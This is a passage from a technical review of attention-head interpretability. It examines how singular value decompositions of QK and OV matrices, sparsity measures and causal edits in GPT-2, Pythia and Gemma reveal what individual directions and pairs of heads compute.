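Rank-1 pieces can also come from splitting the weights directly, without a dictionary of activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the query and key weights of a 67-million-parameter model this way, possibly into more pieces than the rank of the matrix. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter on any given input. One query piece, which matters on 97% of tokens, works with two key pieces. With one, it directs attention to recent tokens, and with the other, to punctuation and line breaks further back. QK diagonalization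 would have to represent that query piece twice.

### Telling one wide feature from several narrow ones

None of these methods can by itself distinguish a wide feature from several narrow ones in superposition. If seven unrelated features lay in a plane at the same angles as the seven days of the week, every score d_i^T Ω d_j would be the same as for the days, and so would the singular value decomposition. Contrastive covariances would also find two dimensions if a researcher contrasted all seven features together. Rank-1 diagonalization produces narrow features by construction.

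The difference lies in how the features behave on real text. Feature-pair attribution is therefore the most promising starting point, because its dictionary records which entries are active on each token. But the dictionary also splits up features that span several directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that a standard autoencoder must use many directions to represent one such feature, and proposes learning whole subspaces instead.

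Ten features in the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku cover the character count. When Gurnee and colleagues first looked at a boundary head's scores, the highest-scoring pair of features was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" and "the current count is 35–50". They recognized that these features belonged to two curves only after collecting the neighboring features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested which measures of similarity could regroup related dictionary entries in Llama 3.1-8B. They used three entries each for colors, days and temperature. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used to find their circles, failed to recover the three groups. Measures of which entries are active together worked best, including one that estimates the direct link between two entries after allowing for how common each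 is and for their links to other entries. A strong negative link can also indicate that two entries belong together, since entries that cover different parts of a circle are rarely active at the same time. The test covered only nine entries, and Bhalla and colleagues consider this kind of regrouping unreliable.

Co-activation is not always a sufficient test, because unrelated words also exclude one another on a single token. Intermediate values provide a further check. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B places "very early on Monday" towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Seven narrow features that merely shared a plane would not be expected to produce that order. One could run the same check on a head by gradually moving a query from one day's angle to the next and observing whether attention shifts smoothly between the matching keys.

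## Looking for single directions in the attention scores of trained models

If each feature pair aligns with its own singular direction, and a query and key contain only a few of the pairs that a head responds to, then only a few of the H terms in the score should be large. Researchers can check this in a language model without knowing its features. Franco and Crovella (2024) reported this pattern, now called sparse attention decomposition, in GPT-2 small in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*.

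### Why alignment should make scores sparse

Suppose the query token contains feature i with strength f_i, and the key token contains feature j with strength g_j. Writing r and s as sums of features turns term k of the score into

(r·u_k) σ_k (v_k·s) = Σ_ij f_i (w_i·u_k) σ_k (v_k·w_j) g_j.

An entry on the right is large only if both features are present and match the left and right vectors of the same singular direction. We can't observe these entries in a language model, but we can compute the H terms on the left. The prediction also assumes that the features a head ignores are nearly perpendicular to its singular vectors. Otherwise, many small overlaps could add up to large terms.

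Franco and colleagues tested the prediction in a toy model with four feature pairs of interest. Late in training, tokens containing one of the pairs produced one large term, whose size varied with the strengths of the two features. The terms were less sparse when two pairs were present, and much less sparse when none were.

### Relative attention

A large term in a score need not affect attention. If a term adds 10 to the score of every key, softmax ignores it. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore decompose relative attention, which is a key's score minus the average score of the other keys. With m keys,

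relative attention on key j = score_j − (1/(m − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} score_i.

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so the same decomposition applies, with s_j replaced by s_j minus the average of the other key vectors. In the made-up head with the "Mary" and "aunt's name" pairs, the four keys scored 5, 3, 2 and 0. The relative attention on "Sue" is 5 − (3 + 2 + 0)/3 = 3.33. The direction with σ = 3 contributes 2 of the 3.33, and the one with σ = 2 contributes 1.33.

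Franco and Crovella's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, notes that relative attention is positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of the attention. It can also be positive when a token gets less than an equal share. For example, if four tokens have scores of 3, 6, 0 and 0, the relative attention on the first is 1, but that token gets only 5% of the attention.

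Averaging the other keys can also hide the most important comparison. The closest rival to "Sue" is "Jones", and the whole difference between their scores comes from the direction with σ = 2, yet relative attention includes a second direction. Franco, Rohr and colleagues replaced relative attention with the actual softmax weights in their later work on prompt-specific circuits, because the linear substitute had introduced spurious components into their results.

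### Two ways to count directions

Franco and colleagues use two measures of sparsity. They took one from Rolls and Tovee, who studied neurons in the primate visual cortex in 1995. For a list v of H terms,

S(v) = (average of |v_k|)² / (average of v_k²).

S is 1 if all the terms have the same size and 1/H if only one is nonzero. Multiplying S by H gives an effective number of terms. For example, if five terms are equal and the rest are zero, H × S is 5.

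The other measure, N_recon, is the smallest number of terms whose sum is at least the relative attention. Both terms are needed for "Sue", so N_recon is 2. The table shows both measures for some invented lists of 64 terms.

| Nonzero terms | Sum | S | 64 × S | N_recon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.016 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 0.031 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5, 1 | 6 | 0.022 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5, 4, −4, −3 | 2 | 0.061 | 3.9 | 1 |
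| 0.1, repeated 64 times | 6.4 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

The fourth row shows how N_recon can mislead. The sum is 5 + 4 − 4 − 3 = 2, and the first term alone exceeds it, so N_recon is 1 even though four terms are large. An analyst who kept only that term would miss another large term that raises the score and two that lower it. S doesn't have this problem because it uses absolute values.

Cancellation can make N_recon small even when the terms are pure noise. Suppose the 64 terms are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If their sum is one standard deviation above zero, the four or five largest terms are usually enough to reach it, and if it is two standard deviations above, about nine are enough. So a count of three or four out of 64 is impressive only if the relative attention is much larger than chance would produce.

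Chance affects S too, though less. Independent normal terms give an S of about 0.64 rather than 1. Each term of an attention score is the product of two readings, and if both are normal and independent, S drops to about 0.41. Unequal singular values lower it further. A measured S should therefore be compared with the S of a head that has the same singular values.

### The indirect object identification task

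Most of the measurements use a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out in 2023 which heads GPT-2 small uses for this task, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues later identified the corresponding heads in Pythia-160M.

Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and reduce later heads' attention to that name. Name movers then attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Because researchers know which token each head should attend to, they can look for the singular directions that produce that attention.

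### Measurements in Pythia and GPT-2

Franco and colleagues followed 12 IOI heads through the public training checkpoints of Pythia-160M, using a single prompt in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew. The heads were four name movers, three S-inhibition heads, three induction heads, one previous-token head and one copy-suppression head.

The average S over these heads fell during training, along a curve similar to the toy model's with one pair. N_recon also fell, and typically only 1 to 4 directions were needed. Some heads remained much less sparse than others, perhaps because more features affect them.

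To test whether a few large singular values could explain the result, the researchers randomly rotated each head's singular vectors and kept its singular values. S no longer fell. Sparsity therefore depends on the directions of the singular vectors relative to the model's activations, not just on the singular values. The researchers report this control only for S, although it is more important for N_recon.

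The rotation also changes Ω, so the rotated head computes different scores. A stricter control would keep the scores and change only how they are split into terms. Each score is the dot product of two vectors, one containing the query's readings √σ_k (r·u_k) and the other the key's readings √σ_k (v_k·s). Applying the same random rotation to both vectors leaves the score unchanged but produces 64 new terms. If those terms were as sparse as the original ones, the singular vectors would have no special status.

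These results come from one prompt, so they may depend on its text. In GPT-2 small, N_recon was small for most heads over 128 IOI prompts with varied names, objects and wording, though it differed from head to head.

In 2024, Franco and Crovella had already examined 256 IOI prompts, using raw scores instead of relative attention. They treated the largest set of terms with a sum of zero or less as noise and counted the rest. This amounts to the N_recon rule, since the remaining terms must add up to at least the whole score. They usually counted 20 or fewer terms, and often just 2 or 3. Counts were also small on 256 ordinary text excerpts. Both tests covered only cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token, and excluded attention to the first token, which tends to receive unused attention.

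The directions also recurred from prompt to prompt, which is better evidence of a stable function than a low count on one prompt. Four heads show the range:

- An S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8) consistently used about six directions.
- A name mover (head 9 in layer 9) used a larger set, with 12 directions appearing in at least 100 cases.
- A duplicate-token head (head 0 in layer 3), which looks for an earlier copy of the current token, used a broad range of directions. This makes sense, since it may have to compare everything that identifies a token.
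- A previous-token head (head 11 in layer 4) mainly used one direction.

The last result is doubtful. With only one direction, a query attends most to the key with either the highest or the lowest reading along it. The head could therefore attend most to the previous token at every position only if the readings of successive tokens alternately set a new high and a new low. The head probably needs other directions too, and the count may have missed them because their terms partly cancel in the raw score.

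Heads that were not attending strongly to a token also had sparse scores, but from an entirely different set of directions. The toy model's scores were not sparse when its features of interest were absent, so GPT-2 does not fully match the toy model. This may be because real heads also respond to features that reduce attention, whereas every target in the toy experiment was zero or positive. Franco and Crovella observed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend. Their noise rule discards those terms, and they describe the rule as perhaps too permissive.

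A more recent method by Franco, Rohr and colleagues counts directions differently. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, such as attention heads, and searches for the outputs and singular directions that keep a head's attention on a token. A signal is one component's contribution along the selected directions. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, signals with one direction were the most common kind on every task shown.

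This supports the view that components communicate through narrow channels, but a head can receive many signals along different directions. The search also stops once attention falls below a threshold, so the selected signals may not account for the whole score. In the main IOI experiments, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, which is 12.5% for 20 tokens.

### What a sparse score leaves open

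Alignment implies sparse scores when few features are present, but nobody has shown that sparse scores imply alignment. Suppose six feature pairs share one singular direction, as the weakest pairs did in the toy model with more pairs than dimensions. If a query and key contain just one of the six, the score has one large term, and S and N_recon are the same as they would be if that pair were the only one on that direction.

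Sparse scores therefore don't show whether a direction is private or shared. A head with 64 dimensions and several hundred pairs could consistently produce sparse scores as long as few pairs were present at a time.

Sparse scores can also arise if the singular vectors align with a few directions along which token vectors in the residual stream have large components, instead of with individual features. Random rotation would destroy this alignment too, so the control does not rule out this explanation.

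N_recon also does not count features. The day-matching head from the previous section has one feature, the day of the week, but needs both its cosine and sine terms to recognize a Tuesday. A duplicate-token head, by contrast, may have many terms because many features are present, even if each has its own direction.

Examples from ordinary text give some evidence of what a direction represents. Franco, Rohr and colleagues took signals from 100 IOI prompts and searched 10,000 text sequences for the token pairs that best matched each signal. For each signal, a language model wrote a short description of the top 40 matches, then checked whether it fitted 20 of those matches and 20 random examples. By a statistical test, the descriptions fitted the top matches better than the random examples for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

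That is evidence that many signals are more than noise. It is weaker evidence that each signal has a single meaning, because the top 40 matches could all come from the strongest of several feature pairs that share a direction. Also sampling token pairs of moderate strength would make the other feature pairs easier to find.

### Large contributions from small singular values

In several Pythia heads, the largest contributions to relative attention came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation for sparsity, that a few large singular values dominate every score. It also complicates the single-direction interpretation, because the over-capacity toy model represented its shared features in the direction with the smallest singular value.

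A small singular value need not mean a small contribution, because σ_k is only one of three factors. With σ = 0.5 and readings of 5 and 4, a term is 10. With σ = 10 and readings of 0.3 and 0.5, it is only 1.5. If a feature pair has a direction to itself and its features have lengths c_x and c_y, the singular value that gives it a score of T is

σ = T / (c_x c_y).

Long features therefore need little gain. In the toy autoencoder, the features of interest have roughly equal lengths, so the singular values follow the targets. Feature lengths in a language model need not be equal, so its singular values may be a poor guide to which pairs matter.

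Sharing could also explain how a direction with a small singular value makes a large contribution. Suppose three pairs lie at the same end of one direction, and each of their features gives a reading of 1. If one pair is present, the term is σ. If all three are present, both readings are 3 and the term is 9σ, of which 6σ comes from mismatched features. But the toy model's shared direction held the pairs with the lowest targets, so a large contribution there would be unusual unless several pairs were present or their features were strong. The Pythia measurements don't show which explanation is right.

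Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that the largest singular value of each query and key matrix was less than 1,000 times the smallest, and usually much less, in all three models they examined. The singular values of Ω therefore differ by a factor of less than a million. This means the smallest are not zero, but they could still be too small to matter, so their contributions have to be measured on real tokens.

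Earlier work found that small singular values matter in other parts of transformers. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that signals along the smallest singular directions of the embedding and unembedding matrices cause attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. Those matrices translate between words and vectors, so the result does not directly apply to Ω.

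Selecting directions by singular value alone is therefore risky. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) interprets the top three singular vectors of each head's query, key, value and output matrices. Taking only the top three singular vectors of Ω would have missed some of the largest contributions in Pythia.

However, small singular values can also make directions harder to identify. The stability bound of Yu and colleagues depends on gaps between squared singular values. The squares of neighboring values 11 and 10 differ by 21, while the squares of 1.1 and 1 differ by only 0.21. The same disturbance to Ω can therefore rotate the directions of the smaller pair much further.

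## Changing one singular direction and measuring the effect on behaviour

A sparse score identifies the singular directions that contribute most to a head's attention, but the model's answer may not depend on them. Later layers might not use what the head copied, or might compensate for its loss. To test this, researchers change the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure the effect on attention and output. Most of these experiments use GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

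### What an edit changes

Let a = r·u_k be the component of the query token's vector r along the left singular vector u_k. Removing the direction replaces r with r − a u_k, scaling it multiplies a by a constant, and swapping it replaces a with the value from another prompt. Because the singular vectors are perpendicular, each edit changes only term k of the head's score. An edit along another direction would usually change several terms.

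In the made-up head with the "Mary" and "aunt's name" pairs, "Sue" gets 84% of the attention. Removing the direction with σ = 2 lowers the score for "Sue" from 5 to 3, the same as "Jones", and each then gets 48%. Removing the direction with σ = 3 instead lowers the score for "Sue" to 2, the same as "Sally", and each then gets 44%.

Removal can push a reading outside its normal range. If a reading is usually near 10, setting it to zero may change the model's behaviour partly because the value is unusual, and not only because information is missing. Swapping keeps the reading realistic.

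The OV matrix has its own decomposition, W_O W_V = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T, in which the two vectors do different jobs. If s̄ is the attention-weighted average of the tokens' residual vectors, the head's output is

Σ_k (v_k·s̄) σ_k u_k.

In the OV matrix, the head reads from the attended tokens along v_k and writes along u_k. In the QK matrix, it reads along both. Editing the QK matrix changes where the head attends, whereas editing the OV matrix leaves its attention unchanged and affects only later components. The two matrices come from separate weights, so a feature can align with one and not the other. For example, the rhyme head in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses rhyme only in the QK matrix.

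Studies also differ in how they treat biases, the constants b_Q and b_K that some models add to queries and keys. With biases, the score is

r^T Ω s + b_Q^T W_K s + terms that are the same for every key.

The last group has no effect after softmax, but the middle term raises the scores of some keys relative to others, whatever the query contains. Appending a 1 to every token vector and adding a row and column to Ω folds in the biases. The rank is still at most H, but the singular vectors change, so "the seventh singular direction" of the same head can refer to different directions in two studies if only one folds in the biases.

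### Directions that heads write

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, decomposed both the QK and the OV matrices of GPT-2 small, without folding in biases. They were looking for channels, in which an earlier head writes along a direction that a later head reads. To find candidates, they used a composition score from Elhage and colleagues, which divides the size of the product of two matrices by the product of their sizes. For a single OV piece with write direction w, feeding the query of a later head with QK matrix Ω, the score works out as

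√( Σ_k σ_k² (w·u_k)² / Σ_k σ_k² ),

where the σ_k and u_k belong to Ω. Scores for whole matrices were noisy, but single pieces stood out. In one S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8), the score of one piece with a name mover (head 9 in layer 9) was five standard deviations above the average.

A high score means that w lies where the name mover has high gain, but w need not lie along one of the name mover's singular directions. If all 64 singular values of Ω were equal, w would score 0.125 whether it lay along a single u_k or was spread evenly over all 64. A channel that occupies one direction on the OV side of the writing head could therefore occupy many on the QK side of the reading head.

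As a first causal test, Merullo and colleagues removed one OV piece by setting its singular value to zero. They then measured how much more the name mover attended to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing the best-scoring piece of an S-inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, except for head 3 in layer 7, where it had little effect.

In a more informative scaling test, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of an S-inhibition head (head 10 in layer 8) with a multiple of one write direction. They used 100 prompts in which the correct name came first and 100 in which it came second. Positive multiples made the name mover avoid the second name and negative multiples made it avoid the first, regardless of which name was correct. The replacement contained nothing from the prompt, so the direction must carry a position rather than a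 name. Random heads and other components of the same head did not have this effect.

"Avoid the first name" and "avoid the second name" therefore lie at opposite ends of one direction, which could be described as a single signed feature or two antipodal ones. Testing prompts with only one name order would have revealed only one end. Franco, Rohr and colleagues later found evidence consistent with this opposition on the reading side. When they combined the query-side signals that reach the same name mover, the totals for the two name orders had a negative cosine similarity.

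A duplicate-token head was connected to the S-inhibition heads through two directions instead of one. Merullo and colleagues found no low-rank channel of this kind between previous-token heads and the keys of induction heads.

Swapping along a direction can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues had warned. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 or −1 depending on the right answer, but no later component reads it. A second coordinate is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Swapping along the diagonal between them shifts both by 1. The output then changes because of the second coordinate, which the model does not normally use.

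A singular direction of a QK matrix avoids this problem within its own head. The head reads everything along u_k, so a swap gives term k exactly the query-side reading it would have had in the other prompt. Write directions have no such guarantee, and Merullo and colleagues tested theirs. Swapping the inhibition directions between nearly identical prompts closed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' output scores on average, and changed the answer as intended in 35% of cases. Closing the gap only makes the two scores equal, so many answers stay the same. A baseline from Makelov and colleagues had scored −8% and 0% on these measures, while a direction optimized for the task had reached 111.5% and 45.1%. The inhibition directions therefore come close to the optimized direction's results without being trained for the task.

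### Selecting from a longer list

IOI has only two candidates, so it can't show how many candidates one direction can distinguish. Merullo and colleagues therefore built a task in which the prompt lists between 3 and 20 objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. Scaling a single inhibition direction could move the name mover's attention to the first object or the last, but not reliably to those in between.

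Along a single direction, a large enough reading always gives the highest score to a key at one extreme or the other. A key in the middle can score highest only over a limited range of readings, and only if the rest of the query favours it.

Moving through a three-dimensional space of inhibition directions worked better. Each object position had a wedge-shaped region where the name mover attended most to the object in that position. With around nine or ten objects, the wedges became thin and began to break up. Merullo and colleagues then set the activations to the region for the correct answer's position. This raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, similar to the unedited model's accuracy with four. Because the experimenters supplied the answer's position, these gains show that the space controls attention, but not that the model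 could have found the right region itself.

Each head has 64 dimensions and the channel uses very few of them, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain why the positions are crowded. The channel looks more like one wide feature for list position. The binding experiments in Llama had a similar result, with nine positions in two or three dimensions.

### Edits to what heads read

In 2024, Franco and Crovella studied the QK matrix, with biases folded in. For each later head, they took the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the directions kept by their noise rule, and either subtracted it from the residual stream or added it a second time. The rule often keeps several directions, so the experiment tested small subspaces rather than single directions.

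With few exceptions, subtraction reduced GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, and addition increased it. Franco and Crovella compared these results with edits to the same number of singular directions chosen at random from outside the selected set. When they edited only the input to the later head, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was generally above 0.999, and their lengths usually differed by less than 1%. Such an edit moves the vector by at most about 5% of its length, so general damage is unlikely to explain a change in the answer.

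The random baseline is weaker than it looks because Franco and Crovella selected directions for their large positive terms, which left mostly directions with small or negative terms. If the earlier head also writes less along the random directions, the random edit is smaller. A baseline with edits of equal size would separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

Franco and Crovella also compared local edits, which change only the later head's input, with global edits, which change the earlier head's output for every component downstream. In some cases the global edit had the larger effect, presumably because several heads read the same signal. In others the local edit did, perhaps because intermediate components altered the signal. This comparison can show that several components read one direction, but not whether that direction carries several features, because all of those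 components could be using the same feature.

Franco and Crovella's 2025 method selects the smallest set of directions that accounts for a head's relative attention, and then the smallest set of earlier components writing to them. They describe the result as having a "provable causal relationship to attention patterns". The guarantee is arithmetic, because removing contributions that add up to all of the relative attention must bring it to zero or below. It does not cover the model's answer or the meaning of the directions. They tested the effect on answers separately and again found that small edits changed task performance. They also traced attention sinks in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B to such signals.

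The 2026 method of Franco, Rohr and colleagues still uses singular directions as the candidates, but considers each pair of an earlier component and a direction separately. It handles biases by adding a constant vector to the tokens, so the singular vectors are again those of the plain Ω. On IOI, the average number of connections in a traced circuit fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Franco, Rohr and colleagues take this as a sign that many connections in the earlier traces were spurious. Part of the drop may instead come from stopping the search at an attention threshold.

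Most of the new signals use a single direction, so removing them comes closer to testing the single-direction interpretation on the QK side. Removing subsets of these signals often measurably affected IOI performance, and again changed the residual stream little (cosine similarity close to 0.99).

### Several functions in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, make the stronger claim that one head can hold several independent computations along perpendicular singular directions. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of GPT-2 small and the input and output matrices of its MLPs (the layers of neurons between attention layers), with the biases folded into each matrix.

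Each singular direction had a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales it. Training pushed as many masks as possible towards zero while keeping the model's output probabilities close to the original ones. On the QK side, a mask of zero removes the direction. On the OV and MLP sides, it replaces the direction's contribution with its contribution on a corrupted prompt, typically a slightly changed prompt with a different answer.

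| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Completing a range of years | 95.2% | – | – | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The low exact match for years may not mean that the model failed, because many later years are acceptable answers. The learned masks preserved the output probabilities much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping random directions. A small set of directions is therefore enough for each task, but the masks give little information about any one direction in the set.

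Ahmad and colleagues base their claim about independent computations mainly on another name mover, head 6 in layer 9. They describe three of its QK directions:

- The first gives the first token of the text a contribution 20 to 25 times larger than any other token's.
- The seventh separates names from actions. Names contribute about +3.5 to the score on average, and words such as "went" and "gave" about −4.4.
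- The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

These descriptions come from observing the terms on IOI prompts, not from removing the directions one at a time. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established each direction's causal role.

The singular vectors of any matrix are perpendicular, so perpendicularity is also not evidence that two directions perform independent computations. The seventh and 28th directions both favour names, so their contributions probably rise and fall together across tokens, and they could be two parts of one wider feature. If removing each direction in turn disrupted different behaviours, that would support independence.

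A head with 64 dimensions has ample room for all three functions, even if they are separate. Functions that don't overlap make a head polysemantic without superposition, although Ahmad and colleagues describe components as "superpositions of orthogonal subfunctions".

Franco and Crovella suggested in 2024 that a head could respond to more than 64 features if each feature used a small combination of singular directions. With three directions per feature, for instance, there are 41,664 possible combinations of the 64 directions. Each direction belongs to 1,953 of these combinations, so if a head used many of them, removing one direction would weaken many features at once. No intervention has yet shown a head using its directions this way.

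Ahmad and colleagues' clearest causal test of individual functions used the OV directions related to gender. They replaced the reading on each direction with its average for the opposite gender and multiplied the singular values by factors of up to 20. Nearly all "he" and "she" predictions reversed at the higher factors. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do, because almost any write direction that favours "she" over "he" will reverse the prediction if it is strong enough. Reversals at a factor of 1 would be better evidence.

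The evidence from vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, is older and more descriptive. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) decomposed the QK matrices of 16 models. They coloured each patch of an image by its projections onto a left singular vector and the matching right singular vector. They interpreted many of these pairs as links between related objects, between parts of one object, or between foreground and background. The two vectors in a pair tended to be more similar in early layers than in later ones, which suggests that early heads match similar patches with each other.

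Pan and colleagues left out biases because the bias vectors do not depend on the input. However, the term b_Q^T W_K s depends on the key patch, so their decomposition can miss a general preference for certain patches. The coloured images show only where a direction is active, not what would change without it. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a few directions with the largest singular values carry most of the interaction in a supervised vision transformer. This differs from the Pythia heads in which directions with small singular values contributed most, so findings about singular values may not carry over from images to text.

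### Edits that would reveal a shared direction

Most of these experiments would give the same results whether a direction carries one feature or several. Suppose a task depends on a feature pair (x_1, y_1) with a score of 3. In one head, this pair has its own direction, and an unrelated pair (x_2, y_2) has another. In a second head, both pairs share one direction, with equal readings. The table shows how editing the first pair's direction or exchanging the features affects the scores.

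| Test | Private direction | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction on task prompts | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Double it on task prompts | 3 → 6 | 3 → 6 |
| Remove an unused direction instead | no change | no change |
| Remove the direction on text with only x_2 and y_2 | no change | 3 → 0 |
| Put x_2 in the query in place of x_1, keeping y_1 in the key | 3 → 0 | no change |

The first three tests correspond to the removals, scalings and random baselines above. Random baselines show whether other directions have the same effect on the behaviour, but they can't detect sharing, where this direction also affects other behaviours. Learned masks can't detect it either, because they are trained only on task prompts. Training doesn't penalise a mask for keeping a shared direction or for removing one that matters only on other tasks.

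Some existing work partly addresses the fourth test. Merullo and colleagues looked at ordinary web text and found the inhibition heads active mainly in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. Together with the missing-object task, this suggests a single function, broader than IOI, of marking list items to avoid. But observing where heads are active can miss a weaker second function on the same direction.

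A full version of the fourth test would remove the direction on text that lacks the task's features, and compare the effect with that of removing other directions whose readings are equally large. If attention and output hardly change across a large and varied sample, the direction is probably private. If they do change, the experimenter has to check whether the affected examples have something in common. The sample should include moderate as well as extreme readings, and the experimenter should analyse positive and negative readings separately.

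A broad feature can look like several narrow ones here. A direction for names in general would affect news reports, recipes with a chef's name and lists of authors, even if no other feature shared it. The fifth test is more specific because it checks whether the head can distinguish two features. The experimenter has to exchange the whole feature, not just the reading along u_k, because any two tokens with the same reading give the same term, whatever they mean. Exchanging only the reading would therefore always appear to work.

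Sparse autoencoder dictionaries can supply candidate features to swap in the query. If the 24,576 entries of a GPT-2 small dictionary pointed in random directions, the largest cosine with any given u_k would typically be about 0.15. Entries with a cosine well above that are worth testing, especially if they are active in unrelated contexts. If two of them can replace each other in the query without changing which keys the head attends to, a label that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

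## Computations shared among several heads

These tests all analyze each head separately. If two heads in a layer carry out a computation together, the singular directions of either head show only part of it. The labels for those directions may then all be correct and still mislead readers about what the layer does.

Take two made-up heads. From the current token, head A puts half its attention on "Mary" and half on the previous token. Head B puts all its attention on the previous token. Let m and p be the strengths of some feature on "Mary" and on the previous token. Both heads read this feature and write it along the same output direction, A with a gain of 2 and B with a gain of −1. The layer then writes

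2(0.5m + 0.5p) − p = m.

On its own, head A appears to copy from both tokens, and head B appears to suppress whatever the previous token contains. Both descriptions are true, but the layer as a whole copies only from "Mary".

Adding the heads' matrices before decomposing them doesn't solve the problem. Each head applies its own softmax, so the sum of two QK matrices describes neither head's attention. Summing the OV matrices is useful only when the heads have the same attention pattern. The heads then act as one larger head, whose OV matrix can have a rank as high as the sum of their head dimensions.

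### The skip-trigram models

The first toy models of shared computation learned skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram, written [A] … [B] → [C], is the rule that C follows B if A occurred somewhere earlier. In the May 2023 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance.

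The researchers chose rules that a single head cannot combine. For example, if 0 has occurred earlier, 4 should follow 1 and 5 should follow 2. A head can attend from either 1 or 2 back to 0, but it copies the same information in both cases because the OV matrix receives only the attended token. They called such rules "OV-incoherent". When there were more incompatible rules than heads, the model spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition and warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

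Two months later, in the July 2023 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that two heads can follow a large number of these rules with zero loss. The first head always attends to the current token and raises the prediction that would be right if 0 had occurred. If 0 is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output.

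| Current token | 0 earlier? | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | raises 4 | nothing | raises 4 |
| 1 | no | raises 4 | lowers 4 | nothing |
| 2 | yes | raises 5 | nothing | raises 5 |
| 2 | no | raises 5 | lowers 5 | nothing |

Adding more rules of this kind does not require more heads. Trained models are less tidy, with each head implementing a subset of the rules. Conerly and his co-authors wrote that they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space.

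The original claim depended on what the researchers counted as a computation. There are more skip-trigrams than heads, but the skip-trigrams can also be counted as a single computation, "if 0 has occurred, predict the current token's partner", with two heads to do it. The same difficulty affects any claim that a single head is over capacity, since P depends on what counts as a separate feature pair. The May warning still holds, because the first head, examined alone, seems to predict 4 after every 1, which the model does not do.

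### Two heads with opposite preferences

Greenspan and Wynroe then built a task they called "OV-coherent", in which the current token stays the same and the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each sequence ends in 0 and contains two signals, drawn from the numbers 1 to 4, among irrelevant tokens. Each of the ten possible pairs of signals, including doubles such as 1 and 1, has its own answer.

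A model with two heads and H = 5 solved the task perfectly by ranking the signals in opposite orders. One head attended to signal 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other head used the order 1, 4, 3, 2. Whichever two signals were present, each head attended to a different one, so together they covered both.

The rankings also let each head rule out a signal. Suppose the signals are 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which rules out a 2, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 3, 4 or 1. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 4, 3 or 2. Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets support from both heads, and neither head's output makes much sense without the other's.

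A commenter objected that one head is enough if H is at least 4. The head can attend equally to both signals, and each signal can raise the score of every answer that includes it, with a little extra for doubles. On this view, the model did not hold more computations than it had room for. A network may spread one computation over several components for other reasons, such as correcting errors.

One of the experimenters later largely agreed, but pointed out that the models still used the two-head solution when one head would have been enough. So a computation spread over several heads does not by itself show that the heads have run out of capacity.

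### Five attention features in two heads

A third toy model more closely resembles the autoencoder in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), started with five "attentional features". Each has an attention pattern A_i, which determines where information moves, and an OV matrix O_i, which determines what moves. The patterns and residual vectors were drawn at random for each sample, while the OV matrices were drawn at random once and then fixed. The patterns and OV matrices were sparse. The target was the sum of all five features' outputs, passed through a ReLU.

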